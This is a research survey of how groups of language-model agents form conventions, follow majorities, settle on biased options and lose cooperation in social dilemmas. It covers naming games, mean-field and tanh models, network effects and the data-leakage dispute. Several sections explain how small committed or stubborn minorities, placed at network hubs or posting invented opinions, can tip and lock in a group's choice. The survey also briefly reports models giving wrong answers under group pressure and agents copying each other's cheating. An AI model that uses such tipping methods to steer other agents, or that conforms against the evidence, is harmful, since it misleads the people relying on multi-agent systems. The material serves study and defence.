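Flint Ashery and colleagues ran the same kind of test on groups of language models that had already settled on M or Q. The table also shows how often each letter won when groups started without a convention.

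| Model | Runs won by M and Q | Needed to overturn M | Needed to overturn Q |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 | 40 and 0 | 6 of 48 (13%) | 1 of 48 (2%) |
| Llama 3.1 | 40 and 0 | 10 of 24 (42%) | none |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 26 and 14 | 5 of 24 (21%) | 5 of 24 (21%) |
| Llama 2 | 36 and 4 | 16 of 24 (67%) | 11 of 24 (46%) |

The critical mass ranged from 2 to 67 per cent, depending on the model and the letter. For three of the four models, the letter that usually won was harder to overturn. Llama 3.1 groups that started on Q switched to M without any committed agents, so Q was not a stable convention for them.

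These figures are rough because each comes from three to ten runs and, in a group of 24, one agent is 4 percentage points. The Llama 3 agents also had a shorter memory and a larger group than the others. For the other three models, a minority had to succeed within 30 rounds, and a smaller one might have succeeded later. A critical mass therefore means little without a time limit. *Mobility, Memory, and Network Structure in Agent-Based Models of Convention Tipping* (Shymanski, Springer and Sen, 2026) found that, in a rule-based model, almost any number of committed agents eventually converted everyone if those agents could move around.

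The newer models in *Benchmarking large language model agent societies against human behavioural distributions* don't match people closely either. The benchmark gives a critical mass for seven of its twelve models. Two needed a minority of 20 per cent to overturn the convention and five needed at least 30 per cent, compared with between 21 and 25 per cent in the human experiment. In two other models, no minority the researchers tried overturned the convention.

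### Small groups and large groups

Since a group's bias can differ from that of its members, it might also depend on the group's size. Testing this with live models would take an enormous number of calls, so Flint, Aiello and colleagues (2025), in *Group size effects and collective misalignment in LLM multi-agent systems*, simulated the agents instead. With two words and a memory of five interactions, an agent can have only 1,365 different records, counting the shorter ones from early in the game. For each record, the researchers obtained the language model's probability of choosing each word. The simulated agents then chose words according to these probabilities, without any live model taking part in the games.

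The shortcut appears to be accurate for this game. In a check with Phi-4 and a three-round memory, the extracted probabilities differed significantly from the live model's choices for 4 of 64 records, about as many as chance would produce. The simulated groups also closely matched live ones in the three cases the researchers compared.

They tested GPT-4o, Llama 3.1 70B, Phi-4 and QwQ-32B on eleven pairs of words, most of them connected with stereotypes, such as "her" and "his". In groups of 24, interaction could change the agents' initial preference in three ways:

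- It could amplify a preference. Agents that leaned towards "Mexican" over "American" formed groups that chose "Mexican" even more often.
- It could create one. Agents with no preference between "White" and "African" formed groups that favoured "African".
- It could reverse one. Llama agents leaned towards "straight", but Llama groups of six or more favoured "gay".

The result also depended on the model. Agents based on each of the four models were initially almost equally likely to choose "her" or "his", but groups based on QwQ and Phi-4 settled on "her" and the other two on "his".

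The favoured word won more often in larger groups. For GPT-4o and the pair "White" and "African", the share of runs won by "African" rose from 63 per cent in small groups to 72, 98 and then 100 per cent as groups grew. Above some threshold size, every group that reached consensus chose the same word. The threshold was as low as 2 agents for one combination of model and word pair and about 10,000 for another.

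Chance matters less in large groups because it averages out. If every agent picks its first word with even odds, the share that picks a given word typically differs from one half by about 10 percentage points in a group of 24, but by only half a point in a group of 10,000. In a small group, this initial imbalance can outweigh the model's bias, and the group may reach consensus on either word within a few rounds. In a large group, the imbalance is so small that even a weak bias has time to decide the outcome. In Arthur's market, by contrast, the first few arrivals have the same influence however many agents come later.

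How much bias and chance matter also depends on how strongly agents respond to each interaction. According to *When Is Collective Intelligence a Lottery?* (2026), agents that respond more strongly reach consensus sooner, but a weak bias then has less influence on the outcome and chance has more. The GPT-4o agents in its naming game came to agree even without rewards.

### The mean-field equation

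For very large groups, Flint and colleagues replaced the simulation with an equation. A mean-field equation ignores individual agents and tracks the share of the population in each state. Here, a state is one particular record of recent interactions, and the equation is

dx_k/dt = −x_k + Σ_i Σ_j x_i x_j P_k(i, j)

The share of agents in state k is x_k, and P_k(i, j) is the probability that an agent in state i moves to state k after meeting one in state j. When agents meet at random, a meeting between states i and j has probability x_i x_j, so the double sum adds up the probabilities of all the ways of arriving in state k. The term −x_k removes the agents that were in state k before, because each interaction gives an agent a new record. Time is measured in interactions per agent.

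The equation is easier to see at work with a shorter memory. Suppose Llama 3.1 agents remembered only their latest interaction and kept choosing between Q and M with the odds measured for their second move. They choose M with probability 0.990 after M–M, 0.005 after M–Q, 0.951 after Q–M and 0.003 after Q–Q. If a share m of the agents currently choose M, the chance of an M–M record is m², and so on, so the next share is

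m′ = 0.990m² + 0.956m(1 − m) + 0.003(1 − m)²

From m = 0.5, the share falls to 0.487, then 0.474, and eventually settles at about 0.06. It settles there from any starting point, so Q always wins regardless of history. Agents with a five-interaction memory always settled on M, so memory length can change which word the group settles on as well as how quickly it does so.

With the full memory, the equation tracks up to 1,365 shares, but most solutions end in one of two states, everyone on the first word or everyone on the second. To test whether each state is stable, Flint and colleagues calculated how a small deviation from it changes over time. The deviation grows or shrinks roughly as exp(λt), so the state is stable if λ is negative. For Llama and the pair "White" and "African", λ is 0.43 at consensus on "White" and −0.45 at consensus on "African". Consensus on "White" can't last in a large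 Llama group, because a small deviation from it doubles after about 1.6 interactions per agent. A small deviation from consensus on "African" halves in about the same time.

For GPT-4o and Phi-4, both states are stable for all eleven word pairs. Each word has its own basin of attraction, but a large group that starts with empty memories always begins in the same one. The order in which agents meet no longer affects the outcome, so the path dependence of small groups disappears. However, a large GPT-4o group stays on the other word if something has already put it there, such as an earlier instruction or a committed minority that has since left. This dependence on history is called hysteresis, and rerunning the group from scratch would not reveal it.

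*In Search of Machine Normativity* (2026) concludes from the threshold that a shared word fails one of the paper's tests for a norm if repeated runs under the same conditions can't produce different words, even where the other word would also have been stable.

The equation also explains why some groups never agree. When Llama agents choose between "less" and "more", both consensus states are unstable, so large groups remain mixed.

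Each of these groups consists of copies of one model. *Who Is the Influencer?* (2026) reports that in groups that mix models, the stronger model's word takes over, a result that holds across seven model families. It attributes this to models' tendency to repeat the majority word in their memory, which is stronger in larger models.

### Networks

In the experiments so far, any agent could meet any other. Agents in real systems usually have fixed contacts, so Passaro, Flint and colleagues (2026) placed between 1,000 and 100,000 simulated agents on four types of network in *Network topology shapes consensus and vulnerability in LLM populations*. These agents also follow the extracted policies rather than running live models, and they use the same eleven word pairs. In the first network, every agent is connected to every other. In the second, most agents have a few neighbours, but some, called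 hubs, have very many. In the third, the number of neighbours varies much less between agents, and in the fourth, every agent has exactly four.

For three of the four models, groups took longer to agree in sparser networks. When each QwQ agent had four neighbours, consensus took between 1.3 and 12.2 times as long as in the fully connected group. With 16 neighbours it never took more than 1.8 times as long, so a modest number of extra contacts removes most of the delay. Llama did not follow this pattern, and for three word pairs its groups agreed faster the sparser the network was.

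Part of the delay comes from neighbouring agents that agree with each other on a word the rest of the population is abandoning. When Passaro and colleagues reshuffled each agent's contacts before every interaction, keeping only the number of contacts the same, the ten slowest cases reached consensus 45 per cent sooner.

The network seldom changed which word won. In 40 of 42 combinations of model and word pair, the same word won most runs on every network. Both exceptions involved GPT-4o. In one, "she" won 95 per cent of runs in fully connected groups of 1,000 agents and all runs in larger ones, but when each agent had only four neighbours, "he" won 71 per cent of runs with 1,000 agents and all runs with 100,000. The reversal became stronger as the groups grew, so it can't be a chance effect of small groups.

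Sparse networks can also produce agreement that fully connected networks don't. Llama groups of 1,000 or more never agreed on "young" or "old" when every agent was connected to every other, but they always did on the two most even networks. This effect disappeared when the contacts were reshuffled, so it depends on agents meeting the same neighbours repeatedly.

The network had its largest effect on committed minorities. Passaro and colleagues placed the committed agents at the hubs, at random positions, or at the positions with the fewest neighbours. The table gives the median critical mass over all models and word pairs, with 10,000 agents.

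| Placement | Network with large hubs | More even network |
|---|---|---|
| Hubs | 2.6% | 6.4% |
| Random | 16.0% | 12.8% |
| Fewest neighbours | 34.9% | 15.4% |

On the network with large hubs, an attacker who places agents at the hubs therefore needs about a sixth as many as one who places them at random. Individual results varied widely around the medians, though. In 27 cases, the convention held until at least 95 per cent of the agents were committed to the other word.

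A rough calculation suggests that the outcome depends on how often ordinary agents meet a committed one. The best-connected 2.5 per cent of agents have about 55 neighbours each, compared with an average of 8.6. If every link is used equally often, they fill 0.025 × 55/8.6, or about 16 per cent, of the places in all interactions. A random 16 per cent of agents would fill the same share, and the least connected 35 per cent, who have four or five neighbours each, would fill roughly the same. The three critical masses therefore provide nearly the same amount of contact, although they differ greatly in size.

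With random placement, conventions in GPT-4o and Phi-4 groups were harder to overturn when the groups were fully connected than on any other network. For Phi-4, the median critical mass for the favoured word was 29 per cent in fully connected groups and 13 per cent when each agent had four neighbours. Tests on fully connected groups may therefore overstate how robust a convention is, though not in every case, because the order was reversed for Llama's favoured words.

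The policies make these large simulations possible by greatly simplifying the agents. A simulated agent can draw on only its last five interactions and two words. It can't detect over a longer conversation that its partners keep changing, or that some may be stubborn on purpose. Flint and colleagues found a close match with live models in a simple game, but the match may not extend to agents with long memories and real tasks.

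### Are the models repeating what they have read?

In *Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage*, Barrie and Törnberg (2025) dispute that the groups in the original experiment developed conventions spontaneously. The first of their two objections is that the simulation's code trims an agent's list of words after a match, which makes another match on the same word more likely. If so, the consensus is partly a result of how the code handles these lists.

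Barrie and Törnberg's main objection is data leakage. The models' training text probably includes research on coordination games and conventions, so the agents may recognise the situation and reproduce the published result. They gave the rules to 14 models, ten times each, and asked whether the set-up resembled a known theory, what the best move was after a match, and how the game would converge. Most models recognised a coordination game and said that a player should repeat a choice that had matched. Many, though fewer, predicted the final convergence.

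Newer models probably recognise such games too. *The PIMMUR Principles* (2025) asked six frontier models to infer the purpose of published simulations from the instructions alone. The purpose stayed hidden in only 15.8 per cent of the simulations in the category made up mainly of classical game-theory scenarios.

*Reply to "Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage"* (2025) reports that every model tested, when asked, wrongly answered that it was playing against one partner. Several also advised sticking with the first successful choice for the rest of the game. In a group, that advice would prevent consensus, because different pairs first match on different letters. But the agents didn't follow it. In the Q and M experiment, an agent that had matched on Q and then met a partner that chose M switched to M 94 per cent of the time.

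The reply also argues that leakage cannot explain the other findings. The literature on coordination games gives no reason for one letter to win over another, yet groups favoured particular letters, and the favourites differed between models. Llama 3.1 groups abandoned an established consensus without outside pressure, the opposite of the textbook advice. Committed minorities could overturn conventions, so the agents were responding to their partners rather than following a memorised strategy.

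The reply answers the first objection by defending the trimming as a standard part of the naming game. The later work on group size answers it better, because its agents reach consensus without a list to trim. Each agent only adds its latest interaction to its record and drops the oldest.

The second objection is partly right. Barrie and Törnberg show that models know enough about these games that consensus alone is weak evidence that they worked out how to coordinate for themselves. The success of committed minorities doesn't answer the objection, because an agent applying a textbook rule would also switch once most of its recent partners used another word. Collective bias is much harder to attribute to remembered research, particularly when the options are random strings that no study has discussed. Associations learned in training may well affect the bias when the options are words such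 as "her" and "his", but that is different from repeating an experiment's result.

How much the dispute matters depends on what the experiments are for. A developer who runs many copies of a model needs to know that they may all settle on one option, and how many hostile agents could move them to another, whether or not the model's training data described such games. The problem is more serious for a social scientist who uses the models as stand-ins for people, because a simulation that repeats published findings can't confirm them. Barrie and Törnberg suggest testing models on a completely new game, but someone would first have to invent one from which researchers could also learn something about people.

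## Majority following: groups of models that stay where they were pushed

In the naming game, an agent learns about the group only through its partners, one at a time. In many real systems, an agent sees everyone's position at once, for example in a tally of votes or a thread of replies. It can then follow the majority directly, which can keep the whole group on an option its members would not otherwise choose.

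### The majority force

De Marzo, Castellano and Garcia (2025; final version in *Science Advances*, 2026) studied a simple case in *AI Agents Can Coordinate Beyond Human Scale*. Each agent supports one of two meaningless options, "k" or "z", and the group starts evenly split. At each step, a randomly chosen agent sees a list of all the other agents and the options they support, then chooses again. It has no memory of earlier steps and isn't shown its own current choice. The prompt calls the other agents its friends but doesn't ask it to agree with them.

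The researchers ran groups of 50 agents until each agent had chosen about ten times. Groups of GPT-4 Turbo or Claude 3 Opus agents became unanimous in all 20 runs, while groups of GPT-3.5 Turbo or Claude 3 Haiku agents never did.

To explain the difference, De Marzo and colleagues measured how an agent's choice depends on the state of the group. Let m be the share of agents on the first option minus the share on the second, so that m is 0 when the group is evenly split, 1 when everyone supports the first option and −1 when everyone supports the second. For nine of the ten models tested, the probability of choosing the first option was close to

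P(m) = ½[tanh(βm) + 1]

The hyperbolic tangent, tanh, is an S-shaped curve that rises from −1 to 1. The number β is the majority force. An agent with β = 0 chooses at random, and one with a large β almost always joins the majority.

Suppose 55 per cent of a group support the first option, so m is 0.1. If β is 2, the next agent chooses that option with a probability of about 60 per cent, so the lead tends to grow. If β is 0.8, the probability is only about 54 per cent, and the lead tends to shrink. The threshold is β = 1. The group hovers around an even split below it, while above it chance tips the group to one side and positive feedback keeps it there.

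The same formula appears in the Curie–Weiss model of a magnet, in which each atom points up or down and tends to line up with the average of the others. In that model, β is the inverse of temperature, and the threshold is the point at which cooling iron becomes magnetic.

Unanimity requires a stronger majority force than a stable majority does. At β = 1.5, a large group settles with about 93 per cent of its agents on one side, while individual agents keep switching sides. For larger values of β, the share of dissenters at any moment is about e^(−2β). A group of N agents becomes unanimous quickly only if that share amounts to about one agent or fewer, which requires β to be at least half the natural logarithm of N. That is about 2.0 for 50 agents and 3.5 for 1,000. With a weaker majority force, the time to unanimity grows exponentially with group size.

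For most models, β also fell as groups grew, so each of these models had a group size beyond which unanimity was practically unreachable. De Marzo and colleagues put this limit at about 30 agents for Llama 3 70B, 80 for GPT-4o and 1,000 for GPT-4 Turbo. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's β was still well above the required value at 1,000 agents, the largest group they tested. All four models are versions from the first half of 2024, so these figures are weak evidence about current models.

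Poor counting does not explain the weaker models' failures. GPT-3.5 Turbo identified the more common letter in nearly balanced lists of 501 letters 80 per cent of the time, more often than GPT-4 Turbo or GPT-4o. However, two of five prompt phrasings changed Llama 3 70B's behaviour so much that the formula no longer fitted, so the model's limit of 30 depends on the prompt as well.

AlphaGalileo's press release about the work, *Artificial intelligence is more effective at building consensus*, compared these limits with Dunbar's number, the 150 to 200 relationships a person is thought to be able to maintain without formal rules. The comparison is loose because, as Öz (2026) points out in *1,000 AI Agents Started Agreeing Without Anyone Telling Them To*, people coordinate through relationships, language and institutions, whereas these agents only saw a list of choices.

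### Adding a preference

Meaningless options leave a model little to prefer, and the researchers cancelled any remaining preference by swapping the two names at random. De Marzo, Bellina and colleagues (2026), in *Conformity Generates Collective Misalignment in AI Agents Societies*, kept the preferences in. They tested nine models on 100 pairs of opinions, most of them political or social, such as "globalism" and "nationalism", and a few trivial, such as "coffee" and "tea". The agents again saw everyone's choices and had no memory. Their behaviour closely followed

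P(m) = ½{tanh[β(m + h)] + 1}

Here P(m) is the probability that an agent chooses option A, m is the share of agents on A minus the share on B, and β is the majority force as before. The new term, h, is the bias, which is positive if the model prefers A and negative if it prefers B. When m equals −h, the bias and the majority cancel out and the agent is equally likely to choose either option. For an agent with a bias of 0.2 towards A, this happens when 60 per cent of the group are on B.

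As an example, the table shows the probability that the next agent chooses B when β = 2, for two strengths of bias towards A.

| Group's share on B | Next agent chooses B, h = 0.2 | Next agent chooses B, h = 0.3 |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 31% | 23% |
| 70% | 69% | 60% |
| 75% | 77% | 69% |
| 90% | 92% | 88% |
| 95% | 94% | 92% |

B tends to gain support when this probability is higher than its current share, and to lose support when the probability is lower. With h = 0.3, the probability is lower in every row, so the group returns to A from any starting point. With h = 0.2, B loses support when its share is 70 per cent but gains support when its share is 75 per cent.

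The group is at rest when the two are equal, which in terms of m means

m = tanh[β(m + h)]

For β = 2 and h = 0.2, this equation has three solutions. Two are stable, at m ≈ 0.98, where 99 per cent of agents support A, and at m ≈ −0.87, where about 94 per cent support B. The third, at m ≈ −0.43, is unstable and is the tipping point. A group that starts below it stays on B, the side its members disfavour. A group of 50 will usually stay on B if 36 agents start there, but usually won't if only 35 do.

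As h increases, the stable state on the disfavoured side and the tipping point move towards each other, until they meet and disappear. To find the bias at which this happens, we can plot tanh[β(m + h)] against m. The solutions are the points where this curve crosses the straight line of slope 1 through the origin. When two crossings merge, the curve only touches the line, so its slope there is also 1. The slope of the curve at a solution is β(1 − m²). Setting this equal to 1 and taking the negative root gives m = −√(1 − 1/β), and putting that back into the equation gives the critical bias:

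h_c = √(1 − 1/β) − artanh(√(1 − 1/β))/β

where artanh is the inverse of tanh. For β = 2, the square root is 0.707 and its artanh is 0.881, so h_c is 0.707 − 0.441, or about 0.27. A bias of 0.2 is below this value and a bias of 0.3 is above it, which is why the two columns of the table behave differently. If β is 1 or less, there is no such state for any bias.

Physicists call the state on the disfavoured side metastable, because it lasts a long time but not forever. Eventually, enough agents happen to choose A at about the same time to carry the group back over the tipping point. With β = 2 and h = 0.2, this takes an average of about 150 rounds for a group of 50 and tens of thousands for a group of 200, where a round is one choice per agent.

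### How often groups get stuck

De Marzo and colleagues call a group misaligned when it settles on the option opposite to the one it reaches from an even split. The word refers to the group's unprompted preference, not to whether the outcome is morally wrong. A group that prefers coffee but is stuck on tea is misaligned, and so is a group pushed from a harmful preference to a harmless one.

In one example, 50 agents running Gemma 3 27B, an open-weight Google model, chose between "gender self-identification" and "biological sex classification". From an even split, they always moved to "gender self-identification". When 35 agents started on "biological sex classification", some runs ended on each option, and when 45 did, nearly all stayed there. The same model always returned to "renewable energy", however many agents started on "fossil fuels". Groups of Llama 3.1 8B agents, which are pulled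 less strongly towards the majority, always returned to "gender self-identification". Whether a group can get stuck therefore depends on both the model and the question.

More than 60 per cent of the opinion pairs fell in the metastable region for Gemma 3 27B, about 60 per cent for Gemini 2.5 Flash and about 30 per cent for GPT-5 mini. To check the region's boundary, the researchers tested 20 random pairs for each of the nine models, starting each group with 95 per cent of agents on the disfavoured side. Groups mostly stayed on that side when the pair was inside the metastable region, and mostly returned to the favoured side when it was outside.

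Larger models tended to have a stronger majority force than smaller ones from the same family, but the difference was pronounced in only one of the three families compared. A stronger majority force raises h_c, so more capable models could get stuck on more questions unless their biases also strengthen.

The formula held for five wordings of the prompt, but the fitted values of β and h changed enough to move some pairs across the boundary, so the percentages are approximate. Group size had a different effect than in the earlier experiments. Between 20 and 500 agents, β stayed level or rose slightly and the bias tended to weaken, which makes large groups at least as likely to get stuck as small ones. The later work used newer models, meaningful options and a prompt about AI agents instead of friends, and any of these could explain the difference. The size limits measured on the 2024 models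 may not exist for newer ones.

### Stubborn agents and hysteresis

A group can end up on the disfavoured side without starting there. De Marzo and colleagues added stubborn agents, which always support one option, to groups of 50 ordinary Gemma agents and later removed them. With 35 stubborn agents supporting "biological sex classification", the ordinary agents moved to that option and stayed there after the stubborn ones left. When the options were "renewable energy" and "non-renewable energy", the group returned to its original choice after the stubborn agents left, even when there had been 225 of them.

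This persistence is an example of hysteresis. Each agent still sees the choices the stubborn agents induced in the others, even though it has no memory of those agents.

The theory also gives the number of stubborn agents needed. Ordinary agents respond to the average over everyone, so stubborn agents shift the m that the others see. With β = 2 and h = 0.2, it takes about 40 stubborn agents for every 100 ordinary ones to push a large group from A to B. The group stays on B when they leave, but about 4 stubborn agents for A per 100 ordinary ones are enough to bring it back, because the bias favours A. Between these two levels of pressure, the group can be on either side, depending on its past.

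To test for hysteresis, the researchers started with 30 stubborn agents on one side, reduced them step by step to none, built up to 30 on the other side, and then reversed the process. As expected, the group switched sides at different points in each direction. Across the models and opinion pairs, the switches clustered around the predicted values, with considerable scatter. In some cases, stubborn agents equal to less than 10 per cent of the ordinary ones were enough to switch the group. The naming game also has a critical mass, but its committed agents have to win over partners one meeting at a time, whereas everyone in this experiment sees the stubborn agents at once.

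An attacker may not need many agents. Each agent responds to the list it sees, so a few accounts that post very often, or a list of invented opinions, could have the same effect as a real majority. For the same reason, a designer can estimate β and h before running a group by showing one agent a range of made-up majorities, then use those estimates to predict whether a group of its copies could get stuck on a given question.

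### What the experiments leave out

These experiments measure conformity with almost everything else removed. De Marzo describes the set-up of the first study as deliberately minimal, with no memory, no stakes and no correct answer, and warns against reading it as evidence that agents can collaborate on complex tasks (Dolan, 2026, *Artificial intelligence agents spontaneously conform to the majority opinion*). In the second study, the options had meaning, but the agents still gave no reasons and saw no evidence. The researchers also turned off or minimised written reasoning in the models that offered it, so the agents had little or no opportunity to think.

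Dolan also writes that conformity can cause models to adopt unsafe values. The experiment doesn't show this, because the agents only picked one of two labels. Nobody asked them to act on the choice or tested whether they would then carry out harmful requests.

Dolan describes a related study by Bellina, De Marzo and Garcia, modelled on Solomon Asch's 1950s experiments, in which people gave obviously wrong answers to match a group. Models that judged line lengths perfectly on their own often gave a wrong answer when the prompt said a group had chosen it, particularly if the group was made up of "scientists" or "judges" rather than "kids". The group was scripted, so the result concerns a single agent under pressure, not a group that misleads itself. Later sections describe interacting groups that ignore one member's decisive evidence, and agents that copy each other's cheating.

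### When agents see only their neighbours

Agents in large systems rarely see all the others. De Nobili (2026), in *Collective Alignment in LLM Multi-Agent Systems*, placed agents on a square grid where each saw only its four nearest neighbours and chose "yes" or "no". The three models were small (3.8 to 8 billion parameters). The agents often agreed, but mainly because each followed the same built-in preference.

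Llama 3.1 8B responded to its neighbours more than the other two models did. At the lowest temperature tested, its behaviour corresponds to a β of about 1.4 and an h of about 2 in the notation used above. Because m can't fall below −1, a bias of 2 outweighs even unanimous opposition. An agent whose four neighbours all gave the other answer would still give its preferred one about 94 per cent of the time, so the group can't get stuck on the disfavoured answer.

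The choice of words probably explains part of the contrast with the other experiments. De Marzo and colleagues avoided "yes" and "no" in their 2025 paper because models strongly prefer "yes". De Nobili swapped the two words in half of the runs, which balances the averages but doesn't weaken the preference in any single run. The grid results therefore show what happens when the bias is strong, but leave open how the same models would behave with four neighbours and more neutral options.

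Shared preferences and majority following both raise a problem for systems that treat agreement as evidence. If copies of a model agree because they share a preference, a hundred identical answers carry little more information than one. If they agree because they follow the majority, the answer may reflect whatever the first few agents chose. Comparing the group's answer with the answers that agents give separately can reveal majority following, but not a shared preference.

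### When agents give reasons

*Physics of Agents* (El, Paeng and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest test so far. It covered more than 10,000 groups, most of them with 32 agents that exchanged messages over eight rounds. Each message stated a position and gave one reason for it. The agents either chose between two possible answers to a mathematics problem or said whether they agreed with a political statement. Each agent had its own persona or area of expertise and received its messages in two lists, one from agents it "tended to agree with" and one from agents it "tended to disagree with".

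A formula of the same type as De Marzo's, with a separate weight for each kind of neighbour, predicted the agents' next positions well. For every combination of model and question type, the fitted formula placed the groups on the side of the threshold where opinions harden. Agents usually started with weak opinions and grew more decided, and groups most often moved towards consensus.

The initial majority did not always win. The share of groups whose early majority weakened or changed sides reached 11 to 12 per cent for two of the four models, GPT-4o mini and Qwen3.5 9B. For all four models, groups working on mathematics problems switched from the wrong answer to the right one more often than the reverse. In the fitted formula, neighbours with the right answer also had more influence. For GPT-4o mini, a friendly neighbour who was right counted for about a tenth more than one who was wrong.

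El and colleagues use this to explain why the groups improved. Correct agents may have given better reasons, but the formula doesn't include the content of the messages. The agents may also have accepted the correct answer more easily because they already leaned towards it. Repeating the experiment with the agents' positions but without their reasons would help separate these explanations.

When a question had no correct answer, discussion could strengthen a bias. On the political statements, groups moved to the right for three of the four models. Over the eight rounds, the share of groups on the right-leaning side rose from 75 to 96 per cent for Gemma 3n and from 30 to 37 per cent for GPT-4o mini. Most GPT-4o mini groups had started on the left, so the drift did not simply amplify the initial majority.

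Chance and the network also affected the result. Four runs with the same agents, question and network often went differently. In one unusual case, a group stayed on its initial side in all four runs on a random network but switched sides in all four on a square grid.

*Emergence of Biased Consensus in Multi-Agent LLM Debates* (2026) applies the same physics to discussions with more than two possible answers. It adapts both the two-option magnet model and its extension to many options, and has a similar threshold between disorder and agreement. Neither El and colleagues nor De Nobili added stubborn agents and then withdrew them, so their work doesn't test whether a group that exchanges reasons would stay where it was pushed. It does support the idea that a simple formula can describe these groups.

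### Groups of different models

Both of De Marzo's studies used copies of a single model in each group. *Opinion dynamics and mutual influence with LLM agents through dialog simulation* (2026) compared such groups with mixed ones and found that the mixed groups took longer to reach consensus and that some models influenced the others much more than the others influenced them. El and colleagues also tested a group of 64 agents, half running GPT-5.6-sol and half DeepSeek-V4-Flash. Their formula predicted an agent's next position with a balanced accuracy of about 80 per cent, compared with 50 per cent for always predicting that agents keep their positions. So majority following is not confined to small or old models, or to groups of identical agents.

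Mixing models could make a group harder to trap if their biases pointed in different directions. But De Marzo and colleagues compared nine models' biases across 100 opinion pairs and found that most models tended to lean the same way, especially those from the same family. A designer who wants the biases to offset each other would therefore have to measure them for the question at hand, rather than assume that models with different names or makers have opposing biases.

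## Cooperation and its collapse when agents copy successful strategies

The agents in the last two sections adopted words and opinions that were already common around them. People who use AI agents may instead copy the strategies that earn the most. A user whose assistant does badly can switch to the model and instructions that work for someone else, and if many users do this, the mix of strategies in the population changes. Researchers call this cultural evolution. It spreads strategies that earn more than their rivals, but some of these leave everyone worse off once they are common.

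Cooperation can collapse when agents copy successful strategies in social dilemmas, games in which each player gains by acting selfishly but all do better if everyone cooperates. Social dilemmas are mainly cases of conflict, not miscoordination.

### Three games

*Evaluating Collective Behaviour of Hundreds of LLM Agents* (Willis, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) studied three social dilemmas, each lasting 20 rounds. In each round, players cooperate or defect, then learn how many others cooperated but not which ones.

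In the public goods game, each player has one point per round and can keep it or contribute it. The game doubles the contributions and shares them equally among all players. If four players all contribute, each ends the round with 2 points. If one keeps its point, the other three players' points are doubled to 6, so everyone receives 1.5 and the defector ends with 2.5. Defecting gains that player half a point but lowers the group's total from 8 to 7. If nobody contributes, each player ends with only 1 point.

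In the collective risk game, at least half the players must contribute a point to prevent a disaster. If enough do, everyone receives 2 points, including those who kept their point. The group does best when exactly half contribute, because further contributions are wasted.

In the common pool resource game, players harvest a stock that regrows, such as a forest. When the stock is full, a restrained player takes 2 units and a greedy one takes 4. If everyone is restrained, the stock recovers completely each round and each player collects 40 units over the game. If everyone is greedy, the stock is gone after one round and each player ends up with 4.

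### From prompts to populations

Willis and colleagues asked Claude Haiku 4.5, Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite and GPT-5.4 Mini to describe a strategy for each game and then turn it into a short program. Half the prompts asked for a Collective strategy, using words such as "altruistic", and half for a Selfish one, using words such as "opportunistic". The models wrote 512 programs for each combination of model, attitude and game. Because the programs take almost no compute to run, the researchers could study much larger groups than if they had called a language model in every round.

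They analysed the programs in three ways. The first, behavioural fingerprinting, records how often a program cooperates after every possible sequence of moves by three opponents over seven rounds. Collective programs cooperated more than Selfish ones for every model and game, but the same prompts led to different levels of cooperation depending on the model. In the public goods game, Gemini's Collective programs cooperated in 39 per cent of cases, compared with 68 per cent for Claude's and 67 per cent for GPT's.

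The second analysis mixes one model's Collective and Selfish programs in different proportions and measures the group's welfare. The scale runs from 0 per cent, the lowest total the group could earn, to 100 per cent, the highest. No model did best throughout. In the public goods game, Gemini's groups did well even when all their programs were Selfish, apparently because many of these start by cooperating. Claude's and GPT's groups collapsed when only about 40 per cent of the programs were Collective. In the common pool game, Gemini's groups of four did well whatever the mix, but its groups of 64 reached only half the possible welfare even when every program was Collective. Claude was the most robust in the collective risk game.

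The third analysis simulates cultural evolution among 512 users, each with a model and an attitude. Every generation has four steps:

1. The agents play in random groups of either 4 or 64 until each has played four games. Each agent's total is then rescaled to a score between 0 and 1.
2. Each agent compares its score with that of one randomly chosen agent, and copies that agent's model and attitude with probability 1/(1 + exp(−β(s′ − s))), where s is its own score, s′ is the other's score and β is the strength of selection.
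3. Each agent's model and attitude each have a 0.25 per cent chance of changing at random.
4. Any agent whose model or attitude has changed receives a random program from the matching set.

The main experiments set β to 1, which makes selection fairly weak. An agent has a 50 per cent chance of copying another agent with the same score, and a 52.5 per cent chance of copying one whose score is 0.1 higher. But these small differences add up over 2,000 generations. The table shows averages over the last 100 generations of 100 runs.

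| Game and group size | Welfare | Collective agents | Most common type |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public goods, 4 | 65% | 40% | Gemini Selfish (27%) |
| Collective risk, 4 | 57% | 18% | GPT Selfish (38%) |
| Common pool, 4 | 91% | 56% | Gemini Collective (43%) |
| Public goods, 64 | 4% | 11% | GPT Selfish (65%) |
| Collective risk, 64 | 23% | 9% | GPT Selfish (80%) |
| Common pool, 64 | 15% | 19% | Claude Selfish (38%) |

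In groups of 64, Selfish agents took over and welfare collapsed in all three games. The 23 per cent score in the collective risk game is also a collapse, because a group in which nobody contributes scores about 24 per cent. That score is above zero because the lowest possible total occurs when 31 agents contribute, one too few, and their contributions are wasted.

The pattern held when the researchers changed β to 0.25 or 4, and when each agent played 16 games per generation instead of four. In the common pool game with groups of four and β at 4, the share of Collective agents fell to 12 per cent, but welfare rose to 94 per cent. Gemini's Selfish programs had taken over, and they manage the resource well in small groups, so a Selfish prompt doesn't always produce a destructive strategy.

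### Why selfish strategies spread

All members of a group receive the same share of the public good, so in any round a defector earns exactly one point more than a contributor in its own group. However, groups with more contributors earn more in total. Contributors can therefore spread if they are in successful groups often enough to make up for earning less than the defectors in their own group.

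A simplified public goods game with two strategies shows why cooperation is harder in large groups. Defectors never contribute. Reciprocators contribute in the first round, and after that only if everyone else contributed in the previous round. In a group made up only of reciprocators, each member earns 40 points over 20 rounds. If the group includes a single defector, all contributions stop after the first round and everyone earns 1 point per round from then on.

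Suppose half of a large population are reciprocators. In groups of four, a reciprocator has a 1 in 8 chance that its three partners are also reciprocators. Reciprocators average 22.6 points and defectors 20.75, so copying successful agents spreads reciprocity. In groups of 64, the chance that all 63 partners are reciprocators is about one in nine billion billion. Reciprocators then average 20 points and defectors 21, so copying spreads defection. The tipping point, above which reciprocity spreads, is about 30 per cent reciprocators in groups of four and 95 per cent in groups of 64.

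Willis and colleagues also attribute the better results in small groups to the greater chance that some consist entirely of Collective agents. Their programs are mostly more forgiving than these reciprocators, so one defector doesn't usually end cooperation but can exploit them for longer. Part of the size effect comes from the game's design. The multiplier stays at 2, so a contributor gets back half of its point in a group of four but only about 3 per cent in a group of 64.

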